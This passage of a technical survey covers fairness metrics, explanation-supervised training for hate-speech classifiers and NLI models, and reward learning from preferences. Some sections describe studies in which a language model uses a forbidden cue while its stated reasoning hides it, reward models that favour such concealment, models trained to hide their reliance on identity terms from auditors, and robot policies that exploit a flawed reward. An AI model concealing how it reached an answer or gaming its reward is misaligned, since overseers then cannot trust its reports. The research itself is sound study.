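- *Subgroup AUC* compares abusive and harmless posts that both mention the group.
- *BPSN AUC* (background positive, subgroup negative) compares abusive posts from the background with harmless posts that mention the group. A low value points to false positives for the group.
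- *BNSP AUC* (background negative, subgroup positive) compares harmless posts from the background with abusive posts that mention the group. A low value points to missed abuse.

Suppose a classifier gives eight posts these scores:

| | Harmless | Abusive |
|---|---|---|
| Mention Muslims | 0.5, 0.7 | 0.8, 0.95 |
| Background | 0.1, 0.3 | 0.6, 0.9 |

Subgroup AUC is 1, because both abusive posts about Muslims score higher than both harmless ones. BNSP AUC is also 1. But the harmless post about Muslims that scores 0.7 ranks above the abusive background post that scores 0.6, so one pair in four is in the wrong order and BPSN AUC is 0.75. With a threshold of 0.55, the classifier flags half of the harmless posts about Muslims and none of the harmless background posts, a gap of 50 percentage points in false positive rate. Raising the threshold to 0.75 closes the gap, but the classifier then misses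 half of the abusive background posts.

*Individual unfairness* instead measures how a model's prediction for one post changes when the post names a different group. In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) calculate it as the difference between the probability of the predicted class for the original post and the average probability of that class across the swapped versions. If a model gives "My Muslim neighbour plays the trumpet" a 0.70 probability of being harmless, and gives the versions with "Christian" and "Jewish" 0.90 and 0.80, the average is 0.85 and the unfairness is 0.15, or 15 points. Because the formula averages before it takes the difference, opposite changes cancel out. If the swapped versions got 0.90 and 0.50, the unfairness would be zero.

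All of these measure outcomes. *Challenges in Applying Explainability Methods to Improve the Fairness of NLP Models* (Balkır, Kiritchenko and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes outcome measures from procedural fairness, which concerns whether the model's internal reasoning treats groups fairly. Explanation supervision acts on that reasoning, which does not necessarily make outcomes fairer.

### Lowering the weight of listed words

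Kennedy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model pretrained on general text, on 24,353 posts from Gab, a social network popular with the far right. Annotators had labelled 2,027 of the posts as hate speech. From the words with the most weight in a simpler classifier, the researchers picked 25 identity terms and trained BERT with

loss = prediction loss + α · Σ φ(w)²

where the sum runs over the listed words in a post. The importance φ(w) is the change in the model's score for hate speech when someone masks the word w. Their preferred version, *sampling and occlusion*, first replaces the neighbouring words with alternatives from a language model and averages the change over many such replacements.

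The averaging matters because an identity term can be part of a combination of words that is real evidence of hate. Suppose a model adds 2 to the score for "Muslims", 1 for "vermin" and another 3 when both occur together. Masking "Muslims" in "Muslims are vermin" lowers the score by 5, so a penalty on that number would also discourage the 3 points for the combination. If only one in a hundred of the sampled contexts contains "vermin", the averaged importance is 2 + 0.03 = 2.03, and the penalty falls almost entirely on the 2 points for "Muslims" alone.

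To count false positives, they used 12,500 New York Times articles in which the 25 terms appear equally often, and assumed that none of the articles was hate speech. The table gives percentages averaged over ten runs.

| Training | F1, Gab | Hate speech found, Gab | News articles classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 67.9 | 66.8 | 77.8 |
| Listed words deleted | 63.4 | 60.1 | 89.8 |
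| Penalty without sampling, α = 0.1 | 64.1 | 69.7 | 89.4 |
| Penalty with sampling, α = 0.1 | 69.5 | 69.0 | 83.2 |
| Penalty with sampling, α = 1 | 66.7 | 69.4 | 90.1 |

The stronger penalty cut the false positive rate on news from 22% to 10% and lowered F1 by about one point. Deleting the listed words from all the posts reduced false positives on news by as much, without using explanations, but it made the classifier miss more hate speech, as one would expect if the words are partly real evidence of hate speech.

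Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021), in *Reproducibility Report*, largely reused the original code but got less favourable results. On Gab, the weaker penalty raised accuracy on news from 70.5% to 74.6%, a little less than the original gain, while deleting the words raised it to 84.4%. They did not report results for the stronger penalty on Gab, but they tested it on posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. With those posts, Kennedy and colleagues had seen accuracy on news rise from 92.3% to 95.4%. In the replication it fell from 91.9% to 90.9%, well within the variation between runs.

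Kennedy and colleagues also ranked every word by its average importance before and after adding the penalty. "Muslim" fell by 1,855 places and "jews" by 773, while "infection" and "poisoned" rose. But "stayed", which has no obvious connection with hate, rose by 5,606 places, so a rise in rank does not always mean that a word is better evidence of hate.

### Raising the weight of marked words

The other approach uses words that people marked. *HateXplain* (2020) is a dataset of 20,148 social media posts that annotators labelled as hateful, offensive or normal. For hateful or offensive posts, they also marked the words that justified the label. The accompanying method averages the annotators' marks and trains a network's attention to match them.

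Annotators often mark identity terms. The words they marked most often were mostly slurs, but also included "moslems" and "white". In a post that compares refugees to rabid foxes, they marked "allowing", "refugees", "rabid", "foxes" and "nation". Rewarding a model for relying on "refugees" could strengthen the bias. *HateXplain* takes the opposite view, that marking the names of communities helps to reduce it.

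Either could happen, because attention determines which words a network uses but not how they affect its prediction. In BERT's later layers, the representation of "refugees" already includes information from the surrounding words, so attending to it can help the network distinguish a welcoming sentence from an insulting one.

Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, supervise just one of BERT's 144 attention heads. Their method, Supervised Rational Attention, minimises

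loss = prediction loss + α · mean of (aᵢ − rᵢ)²

where aᵢ is the share of the head's attention that goes to word i, and rᵢ is 1 if at least half of the annotators who marked the post marked that word and 0 otherwise. The second term applies only to posts labelled offensive or hateful. A harmless post about refugees contributes its label and nothing else, so the marks never teach the model that "refugees" is a poor reason there.

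A model's attention can differ sharply from its classification. In one example, the trained attention head put 99% of its attention on a reclaimed racial slur in a friendly remark, but the model still classified the remark as harmless.

The table compares methods on *HateXplain*. Agreement is an F1 score that counts a match when the model's highlighted words and the human marks overlap by more than half. Each of the three AUCs combines the values for the different groups with the formula (mean of AUC⁻⁵)^(−1/5), which gives most weight to the worst groups. For example, two groups with AUCs of 0.9 and 0.6 have a combined score of 0.67, while their plain average is 0.75.

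| Training | Agreement | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, labels only | 0.167 | 0.653 | 0.662 | 0.668 |
| Recurrent network, *HateXplain* method | 0.222 | 0.691 | 0.691 | 0.674 |
| BERT, labels only | 0.130 | 0.762 | 0.709 | 0.757 |
| BERT, *HateXplain* method | 0.120 | 0.807 | 0.745 | 0.763 |
| BERT, masked rationale prediction | 0.141 | 0.815 | 0.748 | 0.854 |
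| BERT, Supervised Rational Attention | 0.539 | 0.714 | 0.718 | 0.835 |

Compared with plain BERT, Supervised Rational Attention quadruples the agreement and improves BPSN and BNSP AUC, but subgroup AUC falls from 0.762 to 0.714. Taken at face value, this drop means the model is worse at telling abusive posts from harmless ones when both mention a group. Eilertsen and colleagues read it this way and describe a trade-off between explanations and fairness.

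Eilertsen and colleagues' own experiments suggest that the low subgroup AUC comes from their training set-up, not from the marks. The figures for plain BERT match those published with *HateXplain*, so they come from a different set-up. When Eilertsen and colleagues varied α from 0 to 100 in their own set-up, subgroup AUC stayed between 0.711 and 0.722, even at α = 0, where the marks have no effect. For the same reason, the marks may explain little of the rise in BNSP AUC, and Eilertsen and colleagues call the improvement over their own baseline slight. Agreement rose from 0.019 to 0.572 as α increased, so the head learned to attend to the marked words, but the fairness of the predictions hardly changed.

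For BERT, by contrast, the *HateXplain* method improved all three fairness measures while agreement fell slightly. Masked rationale prediction, a method by Kim, Lee and Sohn, has the best fairness scores, though its agreement is barely higher than plain BERT's. It first trains the network to predict which words people marked, with some of the marks hidden, and then trains it on the labels. Marks may therefore help most when a network learns from them as a separate task, but without a control that uses randomly marked words, it is unclear how much the choice of words contributed.

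### Finding and choosing fairer models

Balkır and colleagues searched the literature in 2022 and found only a handful of studies that used explanations to uncover bias in language models. Nearly all concerned hate speech, and most illustrated a bias with a few examples. Wang and colleagues ran a much larger test of bias by race, gender and religion, using 16 variants of attribution methods, five models and two collections of online comments. They trained BERT and its successor RoBERTa on labelled comments, and prompted three larger language models, one Llama and two Qwen, to classify comments.

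For each comment, the study compared the attribution score of the most influential identity term with the comment's individual unfairness. For race, the highest correlation with BERT was 0.66, from masking each word and measuring how much the output changed. With Qwen3-4B, the highest was 0.32, from gradients, which explains only a tenth of the variation. Even so, the half of Qwen's predictions with the largest gradient scores had an average unfairness of 5.02 points, compared with 0.09 for the other half. Asking Qwen whether bias had influenced its answer worked much worse. It answered yes for 86 of 4,000 predictions, and those were fairer than the rest.

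Using explanations this way has limited value, however, because the attributions require a list of identity terms, and anyone with such a list could swap the terms and measure the unfairness directly. Masking a word is also so similar to swapping it that some correlation is almost guaranteed. More faithful methods were not reliably better at finding unfair predictions. In a small study with 48 comments, people rated gradient maps as the clearest, but their judgements of bias from those maps had a correlation of only 0.12 with the measured unfairness, compared with 0.43 for maps based on masking.

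Attributions were unreliable for choosing the fairest of several models. No attribution method consistently matched the simpler approach of measuring individual unfairness on a few hundred validation comments. Neither approach predicted gaps in error rates on the test set better than chance, which suggests that much of the difference between models in these gaps is noise.

### Reducing the bias in training

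Wang and colleagues then added a penalty on the attributions of identity terms to the training loss, as Kennedy and colleagues had done. Two preliminary comparisons give the individual unfairness of BERT in percentage points:

| Training | Race | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 3.2 | 0.7 |
| Penalty on input × gradient | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Identity terms swapped in training comments | 0.5 | 0.5 |
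| Swapped terms and penalty | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The penalty more than halved the unfairness by race, but a method that doesn't use explanations reduced it further by adding copies of the training comments that name a different group and keep the same label. Combining the two brought individual unfairness close to zero. However, a model that gives every comment the same score would also have an individual unfairness of zero, and this comparison does not include accuracy.

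The penalties had mixed effects on error rates, but they most consistently reduced the false negative gap. With a penalty on integrated gradients, which add up the gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, the false negative gap by race fell from 8.9 points to between 2.1 and 3.4, and accuracy fell by about one point. The false positive gap by race was only 1.0 points to begin with, and it rose to more than 3, even in models selected to keep it small. Some figures in the table reporting these results repeat across columns, so it may contain copying errors. For religion, where the false positive gap was 5.8 points, the penalties reduced it along with the other gaps.

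Fairness measures can also conflict in ways that better training methods would not fix. Swapping identity terms in the training data reduced BERT's individual unfairness by race from 3.2 to 0.5 points, but it raised the false positive gap from 0.5 to 5.9 and the false negative gap from 10.0 to 18.5. A classifier that ignores identity terms and flags angry wording will flag more harmless comments about black people if those comments are more often angry, perhaps because they discuss racism. Swapping the identity terms in a comment would not change its score, so individual unfairness would be zero, but error rates would still differ between groups. A developer could close the gap by treating the two groups differently, but that would increase individual unfairness.

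Every measure that uses error rates depends on correct test labels, as Borkan and colleagues stress. If annotators call harmless posts about Muslims abusive, a model that makes the same mistake looks fair. Eilertsen and colleagues identified 335 doubtful cases, about a sixth of their test set, and leaving them out raised F1 from 0.68 to 0.80. Part of that rise may be circular, because they found these cases by analysing the model's predictions.

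### Hidden reliance and missing words

A model can use an identity term even when its attributions do not show it. In a transformer such as BERT, an early layer can copy information about "Muslim" into the representation of the next word. A penalty on attention to "Muslim" in a later layer would then miss the copied information. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work that trained models to hide their use of sensitive words in a broadly similar way.

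They repeated the search for unfair predictions on the corrected models to test whether their own penalties had the same effect. Attributions based on attention became much less informative, particularly when training had penalised attention. Masking and most measures of gradient size still worked about as well as before. An auditor should therefore use a different method from the one that training penalised. Apart from the penalty, nothing in training pushed these models to mislead an auditor, so a developer who wanted to hide a bias might still succeed.

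The word list is a weaker point because it can omit relevant words. Kennedy and colleagues listed "muslim" and "islam" but not "mosques", which was the fourth most important word before they added the penalty. It dropped 260 places afterwards, so the penalty also affected a related word, though far less than it affected "muslim". Wang and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they penalised only pronouns such as "he" and "her" and measured unfairness with 222 words for each gender. The shorter list worked almost as well as the longer one. But pronouns are common and closely tied to the other gendered words, so the result may not carry over to religion or race.

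Lists of identity terms don't cover posts written by members of a group when those posts don't name the group. Balkır and colleagues point to unequal performance on African American English, where models use the dialect as a shortcut. They note that most research examines texts about a group because it is easier to tell whom a text mentions than who wrote it, and because guessing an author's race raises privacy concerns.

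*Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists* (2022) offers an alternative that needs no list of identity terms. It trains a network to spread its attention more evenly over a text, so that no single word dominates. When Wang and colleagues tried it on BERT and RoBERTa, it reduced individual unfairness in six of 12 comparisons on one collection of comments and in at most two of 12 on the other.

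### Explanations that suit some groups better

Moderators may also use a model's explanations to decide borderline cases, and the quality of those explanations can differ between groups. Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026), in *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation—Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*, measured how well attributions rank the words that people marked in *HateXplain* above other words. BERT scored 0.58 on posts about women and 0.47 on posts about refugees.

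They then trained RoBERTa with different combinations of losses and measured the gap in explanation scores between the best and worst of eight groups. The gap was 0.058 with labels alone and 0.052 when the model also learned to predict the marked words. Adversarial training, used here to keep a second network from identifying the targeted group, reduced it to 0.036, and combining the two methods reduced it to 0.030. Learning to predict the marked words raised the average explanation score from 0.55 to 0.58 but did little to narrow the gap between groups.

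These differences are small, and the reported figures are not always consistent. RoBERTa's accuracy when trained on labels alone is 69% in one table and 75% in another. Chance would also produce some gap between the best and worst of eight groups, about 0.028 on average if each group's mean had a standard error of 0.01.

The measure covers only posts in which people marked words. Most of these posts are abusive, so it leaves out the harmless posts that a biased classifier flags by mistake. It can also give a high score to a model that relies on identity terms as a shortcut. If people marked "refugees" in an abusive post, an attribution that highlights the word counts as a good explanation, even if the model would flag every post that contains it.

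## Text classifiers trained to write explanations

Marking the word "refugees" in a post shows that the word matters, but a written explanation can also give the reason, for instance that the post compares refugees to diseased animals. Several methods therefore train a text classifier to write such an explanation along with its label.

Most tests of this idea use *natural language inference*. A model reads a premise, such as "Wet brown dog swims towards camera", and a hypothesis, such as "A dog is sleeping in his bed", and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). In SNLI, a standard dataset of about 550,000 pairs, people were asked to write the hypotheses, and an easy way to contradict a premise is to add "not" or say that someone is sleeping. Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022) found in *Does Self-Rationalization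 Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* that "nobody", "no", "sleeping" and "cat" all predict contradiction, and that a hypothesis predicts entailment when nearly all its words also appear in the premise. A classifier can therefore get many pairs right without understanding how the two sentences relate.

A version of the dataset called e-SNLI adds a written reason for each label. For the dog, the reason is "A dog cannot be sleeping while he swims". The word "sleeping" is enough to guess the label but not to write this sentence, which also needs "swims" from the premise. Learning to write reasons should therefore push a model to use both sentences. How much this affects the label depends on which of the two the model writes first:

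reason first: loss = −log p(reason | input) − log p(label | input, reason)

label first: loss = −log p(label | input) − log p(reason | input, label)

If the label comes first, its term is the same as in ordinary training, and the reason can help only by changing weights that both terms share. If the reason comes first, the model can predict the label from it and rely less on the shortcut. Suppose the two-feature example gains a third feature, the reason, with a value of +5 or −5. Each feature's contribution is proportional to the square of its size, so the shape contributes 1, the background 9 and the reason 25. When the background flips, the total is 1 − 9 + 25 = 17, which is positive, so the model predicts the correct label.

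When the model is used, however, it has to write the reason itself. If the background leads it to write a reason for the wrong class, the total is 1 − 9 − 25 = −33. The method therefore depends on the shortcut having little influence on the reasons the model writes.

### Planted cues in four tasks

Ludan, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues*, put the reason first. They fine-tuned GPT-3, a language model from 2020 with 175 billion parameters, on four tasks with two possible answers and human-written reasons:

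- CREAK: is a claim true?
- e-SNLI: does the hypothesis follow from the premise?
- ComVE: which of two sentences makes more sense?
- SBIC: is a social media post offensive?

They planted a cue by selecting training examples so that all 500 with one answer had the cue and all 500 with the other answer lacked it. The cue was a long input, a present-tense first verb, a plural first noun, or membership in a cluster of similar texts, which a person would hardly notice. In the 500 test examples, the cue appeared at its natural frequency. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the four cues, and the correlation between the model's answers and the cue.

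| Task | No cue: labels | No cue: reasons | Cue: labels | Cue: reasons | Correlation: labels | Correlation: reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREAK | 84.2 | 85.0 | 69.1 | 79.1 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| e-SNLI | 91.6 | 89.2 | 71.4 | 84.4 | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| ComVE | 97.0 | 95.6 | 91.9 | 91.7 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| SBIC | 79.0 | 75.0 | 68.4 | 70.8 | 0.37 | 0.29 |

(For SBIC, Ludan and colleagues print an average correlation of 0.16 with reasons, but their results for the four cues average 0.29.)

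Explanations helped most where the model trained on labels alone relied heavily on the cue. On ComVE, that model had hardly picked up the cue, and explanations made no difference to accuracy. In a further test on e-SNLI, the cue was a word such as "woman" or "girl" in the premise. Explanations raised accuracy from 55.8% to 86.6% and lowered the correlation from 0.68 to 0.08. Ludan and colleagues warn that their results do not show that the method reduces social bias, because the cue had nothing to do with the task and the people who wrote the labels and explanations had no prejudice about it to pass on.

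Because the planted cue fits every training label, more labels of the same kind should not help. Ludan and colleagues checked this with the cluster cue on e-SNLI, using 1,000 and 4,000 training examples and different shares of exceptions:

| Exceptions to the cue | Labels, 1,000 | Labels, 4,000 | Reasons, 1,000 | Reasons, 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4 | 58.8 | 79.8 | 87.6 |
| About 5% | 81.0 | 83.2 | 86.8 | 91.0 |
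| About 10% | 84.2 | 88.4 | 87.0 | 89.8 |
| About 20% | 85.8 | 90.8 | 82.8 | 90.6 |
| About 40% | 91.4 | 94.4 | 86.8 | 89.8 |

When the data contained no exceptions, quadrupling it made the label-only model slightly worse and the model trained with reasons clearly better, so the reasons supplied information that the labels lacked. When at least 20% of the data were exceptions, the label-only model did at least as well as the one trained with reasons. The individual figures are uncertain, because the label-only model scored 61.4% in this experiment and 70.6% in the main one under the same setting, but adding reasons raised the score by about 18 points in both.

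### Scrambled reasons, model-written reasons and small models

As a control, Ludan and colleagues gave each training example the explanation from another example with the same label. Over CREAK and e-SNLI, these mismatched explanations raised accuracy by 2.9 points and the real ones raised it by 10.3, so about a quarter of the gain did not depend on the explanation fitting the input. With mismatched explanations, the model's answers correlated negatively with the cluster cue (−0.43 and −0.30) and positively with the other cues. The average correlation is misleading here because these values cancelled out, making it look better than with real explanations even though accuracy was lower.

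A model can write most of the reasons. Ludan and colleagues wrote ten by hand and had GPT-3 write the rest, showing it the correct label for each example. Accuracy rose by 8.3 points on CREAK and 10.1 on e-SNLI, compared with 10.0 and 13.1 with human-written reasons. GPT-3 had not been trained on the skewed data when it wrote the reasons, which presumably kept the cue out of them.

Larger models benefit more from writing reasons. Averaged over tasks and cues, writing reasons raised accuracy by 6.9 points in the largest GPT-3 model and by 1.8 in the smallest, which has 2.7 billion parameters. A model with 13 billion parameters got 95% of the largest model's gain. When there was no spurious cue, writing reasons lowered accuracy by 13.2 points in the smallest model and by 1.8 in the largest.

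BART, with about 110 million parameters, fell from 85.6% to 46.2% on e-SNLI without a cue, which is worse than guessing. The study measures robustness partly by how much accuracy drops when the cue is added. By that measure BART improved greatly, with the drop shrinking from 30.6 points to 2.1, but only because its accuracy without the cue was already so low.

### When reasons made the bias worse

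Ross, Peters and Marasović got much less favourable results with shortcuts that SNLI already contains. They trained six models with 140 to 774 million parameters to write the label and then the reason, using 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They measured reliance on shortcuts with test pairs where words such as "nobody" point to the wrong label, pairs that a classifier gets wrong when it sees only the hypothesis, and two specially written test sets.

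With few examples, training BART and GPT-2 models to write explanations made them more robust. With many examples, it made most models worse on at least some measures. Larger models generally benefited more than smaller ones of the same family, and the largest BART model avoided the decline. Results for T5 were mixed, and explanations hurt it at every amount of training data on HANS, a test set where shared words suggest entailment but the sentence structure rules it out.

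The content of the reasons mattered. With the larger BART model trained on 1,000 examples, accuracy on 333 pairs with misleading words was 73.8% with labels alone, 75.9% with reasons and 71.3% with reasons shuffled between examples. These differences are not much larger than the variation between runs, but the order was the same on most of the other measures.

In a second task, answering multiple-choice commonsense questions, the researchers compared explanations of why the right answer is right with explanations of why the others are wrong. Training on the first kind raised accuracy on the hard questions by 2.2 points, and training on the second lowered it by 3.7. Cutting the longer explanations to the same maximum length did not remove the harm. An explanation of why a dog doesn't come from a rug doesn't mention whatever shortcut the model uses, so it differs from a mask over a known shortcut,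 even though both concern what is wrong.

The two studies differ in several ways, and neither isolates the cause. Ludan and colleagues put the reason before the label, used much larger models and planted cues that had no exceptions. The natural cues in SNLI do have exceptions, so a model with enough data can learn to correct for them from labels alone. The results with planted cues fit this account, since reasons lost their advantage once exceptions were common.

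### Results from 2025

Later studies used newer models but mostly measured accuracy instead of reliance on shortcuts. In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained LLaMA-2-7B, an open model from 2023, on 18 tasks. The training data placed explanations written by GPT-3.5 before the answers. Accuracy rose by more than 40 points on each of four mathematics datasets but fell on 11 of the 18 tasks.

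Replacing the reasons with blank filler of the same length brought accuracy back to the label-only level, so the content of the reasons had caused the harm. Zhu and colleagues read 100 answers that only the model with reasons got wrong. In 75 the reasoning was illogical or missed the point, and in 23 it just restated the question. When a model writes the reason first, a bad reason can lead it to choose the wrong label when it would otherwise have chosen the right one.

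Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025) had better results in *Regularization Through Reasoning*, where they trained Mistral-7B, also from 2023, to rate conversations for qualities such as naturalness. Training with model-written explanations reduced the error in all 18 combinations of dataset and quality. But training with random words from the explanations, with common words drawn more often, produced between a fifth and three fifths of the reduction for naturalness, depending on the test set. Some of the benefit therefore came from having extra text to predict, as with the scrambled reasons for GPT-3.

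Xie, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations Between Question and Answer via Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception Distillation*, argue that a small model trained on a large model's reasons learns spurious links between question and answer when those reasons do not support the answers. They train the small model to answer from correct reasons and to revise incorrect ones.

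### Learning what an explanation means

All these methods assume that a model can connect a reason with the task. Hase and Bansal tested this assumption in their artificial counting task, where the model receives the explanation as part of the input instead of writing it. Each sequence of numbers starts with an index and an indicator. The index 962, for example, stands for the numbers 80, 40, 17 and 27. If the indicator is 1, the label depends on whether the sequence contains more 80s than 40s, and if it is 2, it depends on the 17s and 27s instead.

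A full explanation lists the index and all four numbers, and a causal explanation lists only the pair that determines the label. In one version of the training data the two pairs were unrelated, and in the other they always agreed. Test accuracy, in per cent, was:

| Explanation | Pairs unrelated in training | Pairs always agree in training |
|---|---|---|
| All four numbers | over 99 | about 75 |
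| Causal pair only | about 75 | about 75 |

The full explanation omits which pair matters, so the network has to combine the explanation with the indicator. When the pairs were unrelated, using the wrong pair led to wrong answers, and 5,000 labelled examples were enough for the network to learn to combine the explanation with the indicator. When the pairs always agreed, the network could fit every label using either pair, so it did not need to learn what the indicator meant.

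Explanations that named only the causal pair failed in both versions, as the first section described. Hase and Bansal point out that the network receives such an explanation as two more numbers at the end of a row of numbers, set off only by a separator. They warn against assuming that a network interprets an explanation as a person would.

Explanations are meant to counter spurious correlations, but a spurious correlation can also prevent a network from learning what the explanations mean. A network that learns their meaning from labels needs data in which misreading them causes errors. If the correlation is perfect, the network can misread the explanations and still predict every label correctly. It would then have to learn their meaning from data without the correlation or from earlier training. Large language models were trained on much text in which reasons precede conclusions, which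 may be why larger models gained more from written reasons. But earlier training is not always enough. Hase and Bansal also gave the pretrained RoBERTa relevant explanations from past examples in e-SNLI and two other real datasets, and found no improvement.

### Turning sentences into attention targets

Researchers can also interpret the explanation themselves and give the network a simpler signal. Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021), in *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*, turned each sentence in e-SNLI into a target for BERT's attention. The reason "A dog cannot be sleeping while he swims" shares four words with the pair above: "dog" and "swims" in the premise, "dog" and "sleeping" in the hypothesis. Each gets a target of 1/4, and all other words get zero. Training then minimises

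loss = prediction loss + (λ/H) · Σₕ Σᵢ (aₕᵢ − dᵢ)²

where dᵢ is the target for word i, aₕᵢ is the share of attention that head h gives it, and H is the number of supervised heads. Supervising three of the 12 heads in the last layer worked best. The method is close to the one Eilertsen and colleagues later used for hate speech, but here the targets add up to one.

BERT's accuracy on SNLI rose from 89.8% to 90.2%, averaged over 25 runs. It rose from 79.4% to 80.2% on the hard pairs, which a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong, and from 56.8% to 58.4% on HANS. It did not improve on ANLI, a set of pairs that people wrote to fool models. With shuffled targets, accuracy was 89.5% on SNLI and 78.8% on the hard pairs, lower than with no supervision, so the small gains came from the content of the explanations.

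These gains appeared with the full training set of 550,000 pairs, where training a model to write reasons had tended to fail. But the bias hardly changed, with the gap between all pairs and the hard pairs shrinking from 10.4 points to 10.0. As with the image classifiers, the explanation (here the attention) changed much more than the behaviour. When Stacey and colleagues supervised all 12 heads, the share of attention going to the premise, including the separator after it, rose from 23% to 51%. The conversion also discards the reasoning itself, since the targets omit "cannot" and "while".

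### Reasons invented after the fact

The training losses above favor written reasons that resemble what a person wrote. This makes the reasons plausible, but they may not describe how the model reached its label. Hase and Bansal note that human explanations in tasks like this one tend to reveal the label. A model could therefore use a cue to choose a label and then write a reason that fits, even when the reason comes before the label in the text. Ludan and colleagues use the human-written reasons only as a training signal and do not claim that these reasons show how a model works.

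In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) studied how later training can widen the gap between a language model's stated reasons and its behaviour. Developers often adjust a language model using a reward model that scores its responses. The reward model can detect whether the written reasoning mentions using a forbidden cue, but not whether the language model used it. A response that uses the cue to get the preferred answer without mentioning it can therefore score highest.

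They tested this with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model in two settings. In one, the model solved algebra problems from a prompt that contained the solution and an instruction not to use it. In the other, it chose "his" or "her" for a sentence about someone with a named occupation, with an instruction to avoid stereotypes. To check whether the model used these cues, they replaced the solution with an unrelated one, or the occupation with a neutral word such as "person".

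Even before the extra training, including the solution in the prompt raised accuracy by 18.1 points, but the share of responses that mentioned using it rose by only 1.6 points. Choosing the best of 16 responses with a reward model raised accuracy from 75.2% to 93.6% and lowered the share that mentioned using the solution from 2.7% to 1.7%. Stereotyped pronouns rose from 56.7% to 72.4%, while responses that mentioned the stereotype rose only from 23.3% to 30.3%.

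Ferreira and colleagues then trained the model on pairs of responses ranked by a reward model. Their remedy changes the text that the reward model scores. If the answer changes when the cue is removed, they add a sentence to the response admitting that the model used the cue. A second version adds the sentence only if the original answer was also the one the cue suggests and the new one was not. The table gives the percentage of responses that reached the cued answer only with the cue present and did not acknowledge it:

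| Training | Algebra, larger reward model | Pronouns, larger reward model | Algebra, smaller reward model | Pronouns, smaller reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8 | 13.7 | 24.8 | 13.7 |
| Ordinary preferences | 27.2 | 20.8 | 25.7 | 13.2 |
| Admission if the answer changes | 28.3 | 10.7 | 24.5 | 8.0 |
| Admission if it moves away from the cue | 23.6 | 12.3 | 22.8 | 7.4 |

Ordinary preference training clearly increased such responses in only one of these four comparisons. The increase for algebra was more consistent when the researchers took the majority of 16 sampled responses, rising from 27% to 34% with both reward models. The remedy worked well for pronouns but had little effect on algebra, where the majority figures stayed above 31%.

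The remedy also discourages using the cue without rewarding responses that admit to it, since a response that admits using the solution gets the same added sentence as one that hides it. And someone has to know the cue in advance and be able to remove it without changing the rest of the question. That is easy with an occupation, but much harder with the cluster of similar texts that Ludan and colleagues planted.

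## Reward models trained on preferences with reasons

Ferreira and colleagues found that a reward model can reward another model for hiding a shortcut. A reward model can also learn shortcuts itself, because it usually learns only from comparisons. In *preference learning*, a person sees two outputs and picks the better one, and the reward model learns to give the chosen output a higher score. Developers then train a second model, the *policy*, to produce outputs that score highly. The outputs may be written answers or, for a robot, *trajectories*, which record what the robot observed and did.

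The Bradley–Terry formula turns two scores into the probability of a choice:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

Here r is the reward. Only the difference r(A) − r(B) affects the result, so if the reward is a weighted sum of features, preference learning is logistic regression on the differences between the two outputs' features.

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that should pick up the larger of two objects. In every training comparison, the larger one is red and the smaller one is blue. Let size be +1 for large and −1 for small, let colour be +1 for red and −1 for blue, and let the reward be w₁ × size + w₂ × colour. The reward for the large red cube then exceeds the reward for the small blue one by 2w₁ + 2w₂. This difference is 4 for both the weights (2, 0), which use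 only size, and the weights (0.5, 1.5), which use mostly colour. Both therefore give the observed choice a probability of 0.98, and no number of further comparisons of this kind can distinguish them. When a large blue cube appears beside a small red one, the difference becomes 2w₁ − 2w₂. The first weights still give the large cube a probability of 0.98, but the second give it only 0.12.

### High test accuracy and useless behaviour

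Errors in a reward model do more damage than errors in a classifier, because training pushes the policy toward whatever scores highest. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models for three simulated robot tasks on 52,326 comparisons each, which a program labeled using a known true reward. They trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one.

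| Task | Test accuracy of learned reward (%) | Success, learned / true reward (%) | Score under learned reward, learned / true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6 | 10.0 / 82.7 | 45.0 / 3.4 |
| Feed a patient | 97.6 | 60.3 / 99.0 | 277.2 / 124.0 |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8 | 1.3 / 97.0 | 16.6 / 10.3 |

The last column shows that the learned reward scored the bad policies higher than the good ones. The bad policies were therefore doing what it rewarded, which rules out a failure in policy training.

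In the feeding task, almost every trajectory kept the spoon in front of the patient's face, so rewarding a smaller signed distance from mouth to spoon ranked the trajectories about as well as rewarding closeness to the mouth. The two rules differ only once the spoon passes the mouth and the signed distance turns negative. The policy moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head, which the test comparisons hardly covered.

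Some of the inputs, such as the angles and speeds of the robot's joints in the reaching task, did not affect the true reward. Removing them, which amounts to telling the model to ignore them, drastically improved the policy. Removing them also slightly raised test accuracy, so the comparisons contained some evidence that these inputs were irrelevant.

### What unlimited preference data can and cannot remove

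Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, ask what happens with unlimited comparisons. They study *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains a language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. It treats the change in an answer's log-probability since the start of training, times a constant, as the answer's reward. If this reward is a weighted sum of features and its differences stay small, the best weights w approximately satisfy

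Σw = 2μ

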